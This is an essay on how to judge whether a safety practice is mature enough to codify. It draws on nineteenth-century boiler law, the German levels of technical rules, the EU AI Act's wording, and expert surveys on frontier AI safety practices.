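# How to judge whether an engineering safety practice is mature enough to codify

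## What it means to codify a safety practice

A safety practice is a repeatable way of working meant to prevent or limit harm. It may be a test, a procedure or a protective measure. An old example is filling a new boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. To codify a practice is to write it into a document that other people ought to or must follow, anything from a published guideline to a law. Somebody must first judge whether the practice is mature, meaning settled, measurable and proven enough that binding others to it is likely to help. Engineers and legislators had to make that judgment about steam boilers in the nineteenth century and now have to make it about the most capable AI systems.

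A standard is one kind of document that codifies. Guide 2, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2004) and its electrotechnical counterpart IEC, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, is meant for common and repeated use, and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". ISO confirmed the text again in February 2026, and the same definition underlies *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A note to the definition, reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN, adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Some maturity is therefore part of the official idea of a standard,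 though the note gives no way to tell when results have consolidated.

Codifying a practice can mean writing it into a standard, but also into other kinds of document. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* uses Guide 2's umbrella term, "normative document", to cover standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. Most organisations adopt standards voluntarily, but a regulator can make a standard binding by citing it in a regulation, so a committee drafting a voluntary standard may end up writing law. For example, *Inspection and tests* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires every new boiler on a ship subject to US Coast Guard rules to undergo a pressure test "as indicated in PG–99", a paragraph written by a private engineering society.

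### The four parts of a practice

A practice that an inspector can check has terms, process steps, a measurement method and a pass mark, which is the value a result must reach or stay below for a system to be acceptable. PG-99, part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, has all four. The Wisconsin Legislature reprints it in the state's administrative code.

The key term is "maximum allowable working pressure", the highest pressure at which the boiler may run, which the manufacturer stamps on it. To test the finished boiler, the tester fills it with water at 70°F or warmer and gradually raises the pressure to the test level, without looking closely for leaks. The tester may then lower the pressure to the working level and hold it there while examining the boiler closely. Gauges measure the pressure, and one must connect to the pressure parts where the operator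 can see it. The reading must allow for the weight of the water, so that the top of the boiler gets the full test pressure. A dial gauge should have a range of about twice the maximum test pressure, and never less than one and a half times. To pass, a boiler must withstand one and a half times its working pressure, so one stamped for 100 pounds per square inch must withstand at least 150.

These parts took shape at different times. The U.S. Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, in its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which mainly set a procedure. An inspector examined the boilers every six months and certified his opinion whether they were "sound and fit for use". The act did not define "sound", and it gave no test method or numerical requirement for judging it. In 1852 Congress added both by requiring a yearly test under water pressure. For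 high-pressure boilers, the test pressure had to exceed the working pressure in the ratio of 165 to 110, the same factor of one and a half that appears in PG-99. Congress also defined a reference boiler, 42 inches across and made of iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, with a limit of 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with it.

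That pass mark has lasted, but part of the procedure around it has reversed. The 1852 act set a maximum water temperature of 60°F for low-pressure boilers, while PG-99 sets a minimum of 70°F. The pass mark can also change while the method stays the same. US locomotive owners run the same kind of water test at only 25 percent above working pressure, under *Hydrostatic testing of boilers* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

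NIST found the same unevenness when it surveyed AI in 2024. Researchers had studied model cards (short fact sheets on a model's data, test results and intended uses, written by its developer) well enough to lay the groundwork for a standard. Ways for users to report problems to the developer, which are part of the same topic, still needed research. NIST also noted that measurement standards define the metrics on which a performance requirement depends. Some parts therefore have to come before others, because nobody can defend a pass mark without a method of measuring, or compare measurements without shared terms. Process steps are less bound by this order, and NIST considers frameworks that prescribe only process especially important while good metrics are missing, though the 1838 act is a reason to be careful with that advice.

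### Codifying too late

By the 1850s federal inspectors had a boiler test that seems to have worked. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) uses yearly figures on explosions and travel for steamboats on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 to estimate how many explosions there would have been if the pattern from before the 1852 act had continued. For 1853 the estimate was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, and the actual figure was 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an estimate of 3.7 and an actual figure of 2.2. The paper attributes the drop to the law, especially its pressure tests, but adds that steamboat travel had been getting safer for decades and that government research on boilers may have done more good than government rules. The act also introduced licensed engineers and a locked safety valve, so the drop cannot be attributed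 to the test alone.

The act applied to passenger steamers. Factories and sawmills also ran boilers, but no US state had a legal code for them in the nineteenth century, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 explosions in the country in 1880. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, written in March 1881 from a boiler insurer's records, reports 170 for the same year, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. The danger grew with the industry. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service, and a typical pressure rating had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, an average of at least one a year for every 500 in service in 1890.

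Private inspection filled part of the gap, but only for owners who chose to buy insurance. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reproduces an insurer's tally of nearly 1.7 million boiler defects that inspectors found between 1906 and 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

One disaster finally led a legislature to act. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. (The date is from The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), printed a month later; ASME's histories have 10 March.) The boiler, an older one kept as a backup, went up through three floors and the roof. Burning coals set fire to the wreckage, and broken gas lines fed the flames. ASME puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911,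 and the committee's code, the 1914 edition, came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

According to ASME, some engineers and company officials found the code too regulatory or too complicated, and some boiler makers objected to any limit on steam pressure. Several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Despite this opposition, seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 so that states would enforce "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", and 49 of the 50 states have since written sections of the code into law.

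Nobody can work out how many boiler explosions on land an earlier code would have prevented. But when the Brockton boiler exploded, federal law had contained the core of a workable rule for more than fifty years. That law gave steamboat passengers a minimum of protection that people in factories lacked, and immature engineering does not explain the difference.

### Codifying too early

The opposite mistake is to bind people to a practice before anyone knows it works. NIST warns that a standard which tries to get ahead of the underlying science and engineering may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Such a standard requires people to follow a method that may be wrong, and it gives the public the impression that somebody has dealt with the danger.

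The 1838 steamboat act did the second of these almost literally. Owners had to display the inspector's certificate on board "for the information of the public", and they paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. They thought even a thorough inspector achieved almost nothing by looking at a boiler without putting it under pressure. In their statistics, the act never shows a significant effect on explosions or deaths.

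Part of the trouble was that the people who built and ran boilers did not yet know why boilers exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had investigated this between 1831 and 1836, at one point blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler breaks down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then explodes. But the separate printing of their report was 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Confusion about the causes lasted at least until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

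The successful 1852 act also contained a premature rule. Along with the pressure test, the U.S. Congress required high-pressure boilers to have fusible plugs, made of a soft metal alloy that should melt when the boiler gets too hot and let the steam escape. From 1888 the inspection service required plugs of a particular kind of tin, according to a chronology in the Iron-Men Album (2002). The idea was sound enough, but tin changes in service. The same article shows a plug whose filling had oxidised so completely that it did not melt at over 1,000°F, more than twice the melting point of tin, so a boiler could have the required plug and still be unprotected.

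In *An Investigation of Fusible Tin Boiler Plugs* (1915), Burgess and Merica, two physicists at the federal Bureau of Standards, studied how the plugs deteriorate and how the purity of the tin affects this. Congress had codified the device some sixty years before anyone systematically checked whether plugs in service would still melt. In *Tin Fusible Boiler-Plug Manufacture And Testing* (1919), Gurevich reported on tests of some 1,500 plugs from about 100 makers. Manufacture had improved, but some plugs still fell short. A more recent case, from computer security, is the rule that people must change their passwords at fixed intervals.

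Premature rules are harder to notice than missing ones, because newspapers report explosions, while a plug that no longer works looks the same as a working one. But manufacturers who want no rule at all may also say it is too early for one, as some did in 1914. The people deciding whether to codify a practice therefore need criteria that don't depend on who is objecting.

### Five tests of maturity

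No agreed procedure for this exists. NIST ranked AI topics by readiness in 2024 but did so qualitatively, and wrote that the field would benefit from further thinking on how to evaluate readiness rigorously. The 2025 edition of the plan, by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, made only minor editorial changes. Five tests cover most of what the boiler cases turned on:

- Agreement among practitioners: do most of the people who do the work accept the practice as right?
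- Validated measures: do competent teams get the same result when they measure the same thing, and does that result track the harm they care about?
- A stable threat model: will the account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what means, still hold when the rule takes effect and for some years afterwards?
- Technology readiness: how realistic were the conditions in which somebody has shown the technology to work?
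- Operating record: how long have people used the practice in earnest, and what happened when they did?

A practice, or any part of it, can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The 1852 statute included both the pressure test and the fusible plug, but only one of them came with a way to check that it worked.

### Frontier AI as the present case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. "General-purpose" is what makes them awkward to regulate: the same model may write software, tutor a child and answer questions about viruses, so there is no single use for which an inspector could certify it. The models also change much faster than boilers did. Their developers have taken up a number of safety practices, some borrowed from older industries and some new, which are now candidates for codification:

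- documentation, in which a developer publishes how it built and tested a model;
- incident handling, which covers how a developer responds to failures and reports them;
- outside audits, in which people independent of the developer check its work;
- capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack;
- thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has committed itself to act;
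- safeguards, the measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm;
- safety cases, structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

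## The three levels of technical rules in German law

German statutes on dangerous technology usually name a level of technical knowledge that people must keep up with, rather than specifying details such as wall thickness or valve type. Three levels are in common use, and they differ in how mature a practice must be before the law can require it. From lowest to highest, they are the generally acknowledged rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*), the state of the art (*Stand der Technik*), and the state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*).

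### Why statutes leave the technology open

An inspector applying the US Coast Guard's boiler rules can look up PG-99 and read what to do. German laws more often use an "undefined legal term", a phrase whose meaning agencies and courts work out case by case. The classic defence of this practice is the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which began as a dispute about a nuclear reactor.

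On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces plutonium fuel while it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked, and lost in the first court. The appeal court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that producing and recycling plutonium had such serious implications for public safety and citizens' rights that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeders than the Atomic Energy Act contained. It referred that question to the Constitutional Court, which found the Act constitutional in August 1978.

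The German Constitutional Court's reasoning was partly practical. Technical questions are too numerous and complex for a legislature to settle every safety requirement in advance, and in a fast-moving field it would have to keep rewriting them. (The passage appears in the *Handlungsempfehlung zur Ermittlung des Standes der Technik*, a 2013 guide from Germany's committee on hazardous substances, the Ausschuss für Gefahrstoffe.) An open term leaves agencies, and courts if somebody sues, to make up the legislature's "regulatory deficit". The court accepted the resulting uncertainty because the alternatives were impractical rules or no rules. However, only parliament could take the basic decision to allow nuclear power, and it might have to reconsider that decision if unforeseen developments undermined it.

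The decision also ranked the three levels. The Atomic Energy Act had used the term for the highest level since 1959, and the term for the lowest dates from before the First World War, although TeleTrusT (2023), the German IT security association, credits the decision with introducing the terms.

### Generally acknowledged rules of technology

The test for the lowest level comes from a criminal case. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, interpreted a provision that punished builders who endangered others by breaking the generally acknowledged rules of building. The court held that such a rule must be accepted as correct in theory and established in practice, so that the people who do the work generally know it and think it right. Scientific proof alone was therefore not enough, but a rule could still qualify if a few builders had never heard of it or rejected it.

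The present Criminal Code keeps this level. Under section 319, anyone who breaches the generally acknowledged rules of technology in planning, directing or carrying out construction or demolition, and thereby endangers another person's life or health, faces up to five years in prison. A low standard suits criminal law, since it would be harsh to imprison a builder for not knowing what only a few pioneers know. Outside criminal law, section 49 of the Energy Industry Act also requires operators of electricity and gas installations to observe the generally acknowledged rules, and presumes they do so if they follow the rules of two private bodies, VDE for electricity and DVGW for gas.

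Anyone who relies on this level has to prove what most practising technicians think. According to the German Constitutional Court, agencies and courts may confine themselves to establishing that majority opinion. In a lawsuit they usually do so through an expert witness. This makes the level the easiest of the three to apply, but the court noted that it lags behind developing technology, because a better method has no legal weight here until most of the trade accepts it.

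The obvious place to look for a majority opinion is a published standard, which in Germany usually comes from DIN, a private association that serves as the national standards institute. Guide 2, the ISO and IEC vocabulary, partly supports using standards this way. It defines an acknowledged rule of technology as one that a majority of representative experts accept as reflecting the state of the art. It also presumes that a document written by consensus among the interested parties qualifies at the time of its approval, but this doesn't establish that the document still qualifies ten years later.

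Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed that gap in May 1998, in a dispute over sound insulation in a home. It held that DIN standards are private technical rules with the character of recommendations, not legal norms, and that they may reflect the acknowledged rules of technology or lag behind them. A customer may expect a new home to offer the quality and comfort of comparable buildings finished at the same time. If builders generally achieve better sound insulation than the standard requires, a home that merely meets the standard can be defective.

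Standards have another weakness as evidence of what experts think. In a 1987 case about road noise, the Federal Administrative Court pointed out that DIN's committees include interested parties and that their agreements may also serve to influence a market. A new standard can also come too early, because the Reichsgericht's test requires that practitioners have already adopted the rule. German courts still give DIN standards considerable weight, and a party claiming that one is out of date must bring evidence. But a practice is not necessarily mature because it is in a standard.

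### State of the art

The middle level, the state of the art, drops the requirement that most practitioners agree. Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, the main statute on pollution and noise from industrial plants, defines it as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or methods of operation at which a measure's practical suitability appears assured. The measure may limit emissions, make the plant safe or otherwise protect the environment. An annex lists what to consider, including comparable processes that operators have tried successfully and the proportion between a measure's cost and its benefit. Section 5 requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions that meet this level.

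An authority that wants to impose a filter on a cement works must therefore show that the filter works under real conditions, but need not show that most cement works have one. The full German text of the Kalkar decision describes the effect as moving the legal yardstick to the front of technical development. Officials and judges can no longer rely on the majority view among technicians and have to enter the technicians' own dispute about what is necessary, suitable and avoidable. The German Constitutional Court conceded that this makes the relevant facts harder to establish and assess. To spare each local office the effort, the federal government issues administrative rules with numerical limits, such as the Technical Instructions on Air Quality Control.

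Sources differ on how much practical proof the middle level, the state of the art, requires. In the English translation of the Kalkar decision, it requires neither general recognition nor "practical confirmation". The definition in the Immission Control Act requires assured practical suitability, which a convincing pilot plant might show. The Ausschuss für Gefahrstoffe is stricter and counts only methods that have already proved themselves in operation at companies.

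The recycling of old railway sleepers shows what follows from the strict reading. Workers have to remove the baseplates, the metal plates on which the rails rest, and this exposes them to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of compounds that includes carcinogens. KAN's *The state of the art for hazardous substances at the workplace*, written by the two chairs of the group that drew up the committee's guide, describes three ways of removing the plates. Most firms did it by hand, in the open air or in partly enclosed areas. After labour inspectors objected that exposures were above the legal limits, engineers developed a telescopic arm that a worker controls from a ventilated cabin, and that became the state of the art. A fully automatic machine would expose workers least, but it did not count as the state of the art because nobody had yet used one in practice.

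### State of science and technology

Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act removes the last restriction. An applicant gets a licence only if he takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The authority must establish which precautions are necessary according to the latest science, whether or not industry uses them. According to the full German text of the Kalkar decision, if a precaution is necessary by that standard but engineers cannot yet provide it, the authority must refuse the licence.

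Read literally, such a clause might forbid every reactor, since nobody can rule out every accident. The court avoided that result through the idea of residual risk. The Act does not tolerate residual damage, but it permits a licence even when the authority cannot exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The acceptable probability of damage must be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the possible harm. This fits the usual view, described in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (Marburger, 1981), that technical risk depends on both the likelihood of damage and its probable extent. The German text of the decision sets the limit at practical reason, and citizens have to live with uncertainties beyond it.

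The licensing authority, part of the executive, decides where that limit lies in a particular case. The court thought the executive better equipped than parliament to assess changing risks and adjust the safety measures. The court did not say how the authority should treat scientists who disagree with each other.

The Federal Administrative Court answered that question on 19 December 1985, in a case about the first partial permit for a nuclear power station at Wyhl on the Upper Rhine. The authority may not rely on the prevailing opinion alone, but must consider all tenable scientific findings, including those of a minority. It must also take account of possible damage when there is only a suspicion of danger because present knowledge can neither confirm nor exclude a causal link. At this level, the authority must therefore consider a dissenting radiologist's tenable findings, even if a court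 could ignore them under the Reichsgericht's test.

An authority can consider a dissenting opinion without following it, however, and the second half of the judgment limits what dissenters can achieve in court. According to a 2008 summary, quoted in a statement of claim about the Biblis nuclear plant that the physicians' organisation IPPNW published, administrative courts may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or the resulting estimate of risk, with their own. Judges can check whether the authority looked at the relevant science and reasoned properly from it.

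### Why rigid rules could cost safety

In Kalkar, the court held that fixing a safety standard through rigid rules, if that was possible at all, "would impede rather than promote technical development" and would be a step backwards for safety. The farmer's side had argued that the more dangerous the technology, the more exactly parliament should write the rules.

The reason is that a fixed rule can become outdated after it comes into force. Suppose parliament had specified the emergency cooling of a breeder reactor in 1972, and researchers discovered a new way for the cooling to fail in 1975. An operator who complied with the rule would still have had a right to the licence, and the authority could not have asked for more until parliament amended the law. Under the open clause, the 1975 finding would become part of the requirement as soon as it was part of scientific knowledge. The court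 called this a dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

The argument depends on knowledge changing faster than legislatures can amend the law. It would have been much weaker for boilers, because the pressure test of 1852 is still in use and passengers would have gained little from a clause telling inspectors to follow the latest science. An open term also needs an authority with enough expertise to decide what it requires. The word "sound" in the steamboat act of 1838 was an open term too, but the inspectors had no body of knowledge to apply. In Kalkar, the licensing authority could call on hundreds of specialists in the field.

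Builders finished the reactor in the 1980s, but it never went into operation, so it provided no test of the theory.

### Establishing the state of the art step by step

An employer who has to meet the state of the art needs some way to find out what it is. For work with hazardous substances there is an official procedure, known by its number, TRGS 460. The 2013 edition from the Ausschuss für Gefahrstoffe sets out five steps. (The edition that DIN's *Technische Regeln für Gefahrstoffe* (2018) lists as current dates from July 2018. BAuA's *Recommended course of action for determining the state of the art* (2013), the English translation, is of the older text and has no official force.)

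1. Describe the task. Only methods that serve the same task are comparable, so the description has to cover the substances, the exposures, the duration, the equipment and the workers' qualifications, and say whether the work belongs to normal operation or to repairs.
2. Collect the methods already in use in the industry, including one's own. Sources include technical rules, standards and draft standards, accident insurers' regulations, scientific papers and the trade press.
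3. Look at other industries that do the same task. A chemical plant that decants dusty powders can learn from a food factory. The aim is to combine measures that have worked somewhere, and the guide expressly leaves out methods that scientists have derived but nobody has used, because those belong to the state of science and technology.
4. Compare the methods. Several people from different disciplines should do this together, and they must be able to justify the weight they give to each criterion.
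5. Declare at least one method to be the state of the art, give the reasons and put a date on the finding.

The guide's worksheet for the fourth step has a column for each method. The rows cover exposure during normal operation, foreseeable misuse, maintenance and breakdowns, and whether the data are good enough to use. Some criteria are compulsory because they are already law. For example, an employer must replace a dangerous substance where possible and prefer technical measures to organisational ones.

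The guide also gives advice on weighing safety measures that would apply well beyond chemicals. A process that is safe by design should usually be rated higher than one with protection added afterwards. A few measures that nearly always work can do more than many that often fail. Adding more measures can also create new hazards because they interact, and experts then have to assess the combination afresh.

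Because the method is comparative, it can label a poor practice state of the art if the others in use are no better. The guide tells experts who have looked at many methods to expect that at least one of those in use meets the state of the art. That is reasonable for grinding bricks or filling sacks, where thousands of firms have tried different things and inspectors can measure the dust. In a young industry, even the best method in use may be poor. The compulsory exposure limits partly guard against this, but only where somebody has set a limit.

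Following the committee's technical rules gives an employer some legal security, because he may assume that he meets the corresponding requirements of the ordinance on hazardous substances. He may choose another solution if it protects workers at least as well. However, KAN reports that many companies can reach the state of the art only at considerable expense, if at all. It also reports that a weaker category of "customary" methods has developed in practice for companies that cannot yet meet the limits. Its suggested remedies include a duty merely to take the state of the art into account and special treatment for existing plants.

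### Scoring recognition and proof separately

Computer security has a similar problem, with less to measure. *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, points out that Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation both refer to the state of the art without explaining in detail what that means. ENISA cooperates with TeleTrusT on the English edition of a guideline meant to fill this gap.

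The guideline places each measure on a grid, with recognition by experts on one axis and proof in practice on the other. For each axis, assessors answer a set of simple questions by choosing from three answers that correspond to the three legal levels, and they must give a reason for every answer. The average score on each axis determines the measure's position. IT security experts rate a new entry anonymously before a panel discusses it and agrees on a result.

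A vertical line on the grid marks the moment when a measure enters the market. The highest level, which TeleTrusT calls "existing scientific knowledge and research", is to the left of the line. Experts may think highly of a measure there or hardly know it, but nobody has tested its effect in practice. The state of the art is to the right of the line. As a measure spreads and is standardised, it moves towards the upper right corner, where the generally acknowledged rules are. If attackers break a measure, or its manufacturer stops supporting it, experts withdraw their recognition and it moves to the bottom of the grid, where companies should stop using it even though it is still on sale.

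Multi-factor authentication requires a user to log in with at least two different kinds of evidence, typically a password and a code from a phone. *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a presentation by UNINET, an Austrian consultancy that helped to write the guideline, places it at the state of the art. The measure is widely recognized, since the guideline describes any such combination as an improvement on passwords alone and lists several regulators that require it. It is also well past market entry, as many applications now include it. It is probably not placed among the generally acknowledged rules because a username and password were still the most common way to log in when the guideline's 2023 edition appeared. The same presentation uses post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, as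 a hypothetical example of a measure that has not yet reached the state of the art.

The scores are less reliable than they look in a grid. TeleTrusT assumes that each measure suits its purpose without checking individual cases, so "proof in practice" is closer to a record of use than to evidence that break-ins fell. Market entry is also a weak boundary, since a product can go on sale before anyone knows whether it works. TeleTrusT partly acknowledges this by listing successful testing in practice among the guideline's further criteria for products. Many of the people who wrote the guideline work for companies that sell security products or advice, which matters when scoring expert recognition.

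The association describes the guideline as a starting point that cannot replace advice on the individual case. It has since published a 2025 edition. CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from a member company, praises the two-way classification as unique. Its writer also wonders when the document helps anyone to decide, since it leaves each operator to judge whether a measure is worth its cost.

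### Agreement and proof

The grid shows that agreement and proof are different things, and that the legal levels require them in different combinations. The usual picture of three steps on a staircase does not show this.

| Level | Must most practitioners accept it? | Must it have worked in practice? | Can it demand what nobody can build yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally acknowledged rules of technology | Yes | Yes | No |
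| State of the art | No | Its practical suitability must be assured; TRGS 460 insists on actual use | No |
| State of science and technology | No | No | Yes, and the authority must then refuse the licence |

A legal duty can therefore bind people before their profession has accepted the practice. The telescopic arm for railway sleepers became the state of the art while most firms were still removing baseplates by hand. If the law had to wait for most firms to adopt a practice, the firms with the worst exposures could delay a rule by not changing, and an industry could block any measure it disliked.

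In 1852 the U.S. Congress required the fusible plug before anyone had shown that it kept working in service. Without that proof, German law would have had trouble calling the plug the state of the art on the strict reading. The Atomic Energy Act does demand precautions that have no operating record, but it also allows a licence to be refused. An operator who offers an unproven safeguard still cannot get a licence if scientific knowledge indicates that the remaining danger is too great. A legislator who wants to copy this highest level therefore has to include the power to refuse as well as the demand for precautions.

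### The same words in EU law

European legislation on AI uses phrases that sound like the German levels but do not match them. Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The German version has *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines the adjective of the lowest level with the noun of the middle one. The Act does not define the phrase, and a German lawyer could argue from it for either level.

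ISO/IEC Guide 63, on safety in standards for medical devices, describes the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. It says this is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If Article 8 uses the term in this sense, it is much closer to the lowest German level than to the middle one, and a developer would not have to adopt a technique that only the leading laboratories have mastered.

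Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, here without the qualifier "generally acknowledged". In German terms, these two requirements are hard to combine, because a protocol usually becomes standardised at about the time it stops being advanced.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter defines "best practice" as the processes, methods and techniques that providers of general-purpose AI models accept as the best available at a given time for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Act uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront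 of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

The Code's "best practice" thus rests on agreement, like the generally acknowledged rules, but the group that has to agree is tiny. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. The Reichsgericht could disregard a few builders who ignored a rule because there were thousands of others. If three out of ten companies object, they make up nearly a third of the profession, and all ten are competitors whom the rule will bind. Outside researchers and auditors do not count towards acceptance under this definition, even if they know the methods better.

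"State of the art" in the Code sets a higher standard than the German term of the same name. It includes the forefront of research, so it can cover methods that nobody has yet used on a commercial model. The hazardous-substances committee would assign such methods to the state of science and technology. The chapter commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, so a company that matched its competitors' published frameworks would meet the Code's definition of best practice but might still fall short of its commitment.

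## Testing for agreement among practitioners

The lowest German level, a majority test, and the Code of Practice's "best practice" both depend on what practitioners accept, so somebody has to find out what that is. In a young field no single expert witness can speak for the trade, and whoever assesses a practice has to collect the evidence in four steps:

1. Decide who counts as a practitioner, and write down the groups before asking anyone. For an AI test they would include the developers' own staff, but also the outside evaluators, auditors and government testers who do the same work.
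2. Ask separately about the terms, the process steps, the measurement method and the pass mark. An engineer may accept the boiler pressure test and still think that one and a half times the working pressure is the wrong figure.
3. Compare what people say with what they do.
4. Record every objection that people maintain after discussion, with their reasons and the group they belong to.

### What counts as consensus

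Standards committees have detailed rules for handling objections. The ISO and IEC vocabulary, Guide 2, defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Only opposition from an "important part of the concerned interests" counts. The committee must also have tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity.

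Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC directives, the procedural rules for writing international standards, a committee's chair treats opposition as sustained if it is expressed at meetings with minutes, maintained by an important part of the interests concerned, and incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. If one participant objects alone, the chair records the objection and the work continues. If all the auditors on a committee kept objecting to a rule on audits, the chair would have to try in good faith to resolve the matter. The auditors could appeal, but they would have no veto.

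The definition contains no percentage. The committee's leadership alone judges whether there is consensus and decides, case by case, which interests are concerned. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the participating national standards bodies that vote may be enough to move a draft forward. The draft then goes to a formal ballot, where it needs two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. National bodies cast those votes, so an assessor who wants to know what practitioners think will learn more from the minutes than from the result. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification as an intermediate document until it reaches agreement.

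### How a Delphi survey works

In a meeting, a senior or forceful member can sway the others. A Delphi survey avoids this by asking experts for ratings and reasons anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons without names, and each expert may then revise their answers. Experts who differed only because they understood a term differently can correct that, so any disagreement left at the end is more likely to be real.

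Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts used a five-point scale for questions such as who is responsible for dealing with a risk. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be at the median. The experts agreed mostly at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The survey is a good model of the method, but it is not evidence that any safety practice is mature, because its questions did not cover which remedies work.

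Whether a panel has reached consensus depends on the rule for counting answers. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of experts agreeing, generally with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80%. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* cites an earlier review in which about 26% of Delphi studies did not define consensus at all. The same paper also distinguishes between agreement with a statement, agreement among the experts, and stability between rounds. A panel that unanimously rejects a test has reached consensus against it.

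Suppose 20 experts rate a proposed pass mark. Eleven strongly agree, five somewhat agree and four strongly disagree. With 80% in favour, the proposal meets the highest of the usual cut-offs. But it fails both parts of the rule that Saeri and colleagues used, because only 55% of answers are on the median and only 80% are within one point of it. If the four opponents are also the only panel members who have run the test, a committee chair would have good reason to treat their view as sustained opposition. An assessor should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers, and report who disagreed as well as how many.

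### What experts endorsed in 2023

An early survey of frontier AI practices shows how much agreement a general question can produce. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. It used that term for companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that want to build AI able to match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

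For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only 16.2% disagreed with the most contested statement, that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones.

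Most of the statements were a sentence or two long. The one on dangerous capabilities said that companies should run evaluations and gave a few examples of what to look for, but it didn't specify a method, a schedule or a result that should trigger action. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and defended it as "a feature, not a bug" because later work could fill in the details. The survey therefore provides evidence about general process steps, but very little about measurement methods or pass marks. Participants at a workshop held during the survey said that the lack of evaluation criteria and agreed definitions was among the obstacles to best practice.

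The sample had weaknesses too. The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability, and thought they had probably favoured experts they already knew. About half the respondents worked at AGI labs. The paper recommends that later surveys include more people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. Their absence may explain one result: when asked whether companies should adopt enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, 25.5% answered that they did not know. (The researchers also blamed their own wording.)

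### The same heading with different content

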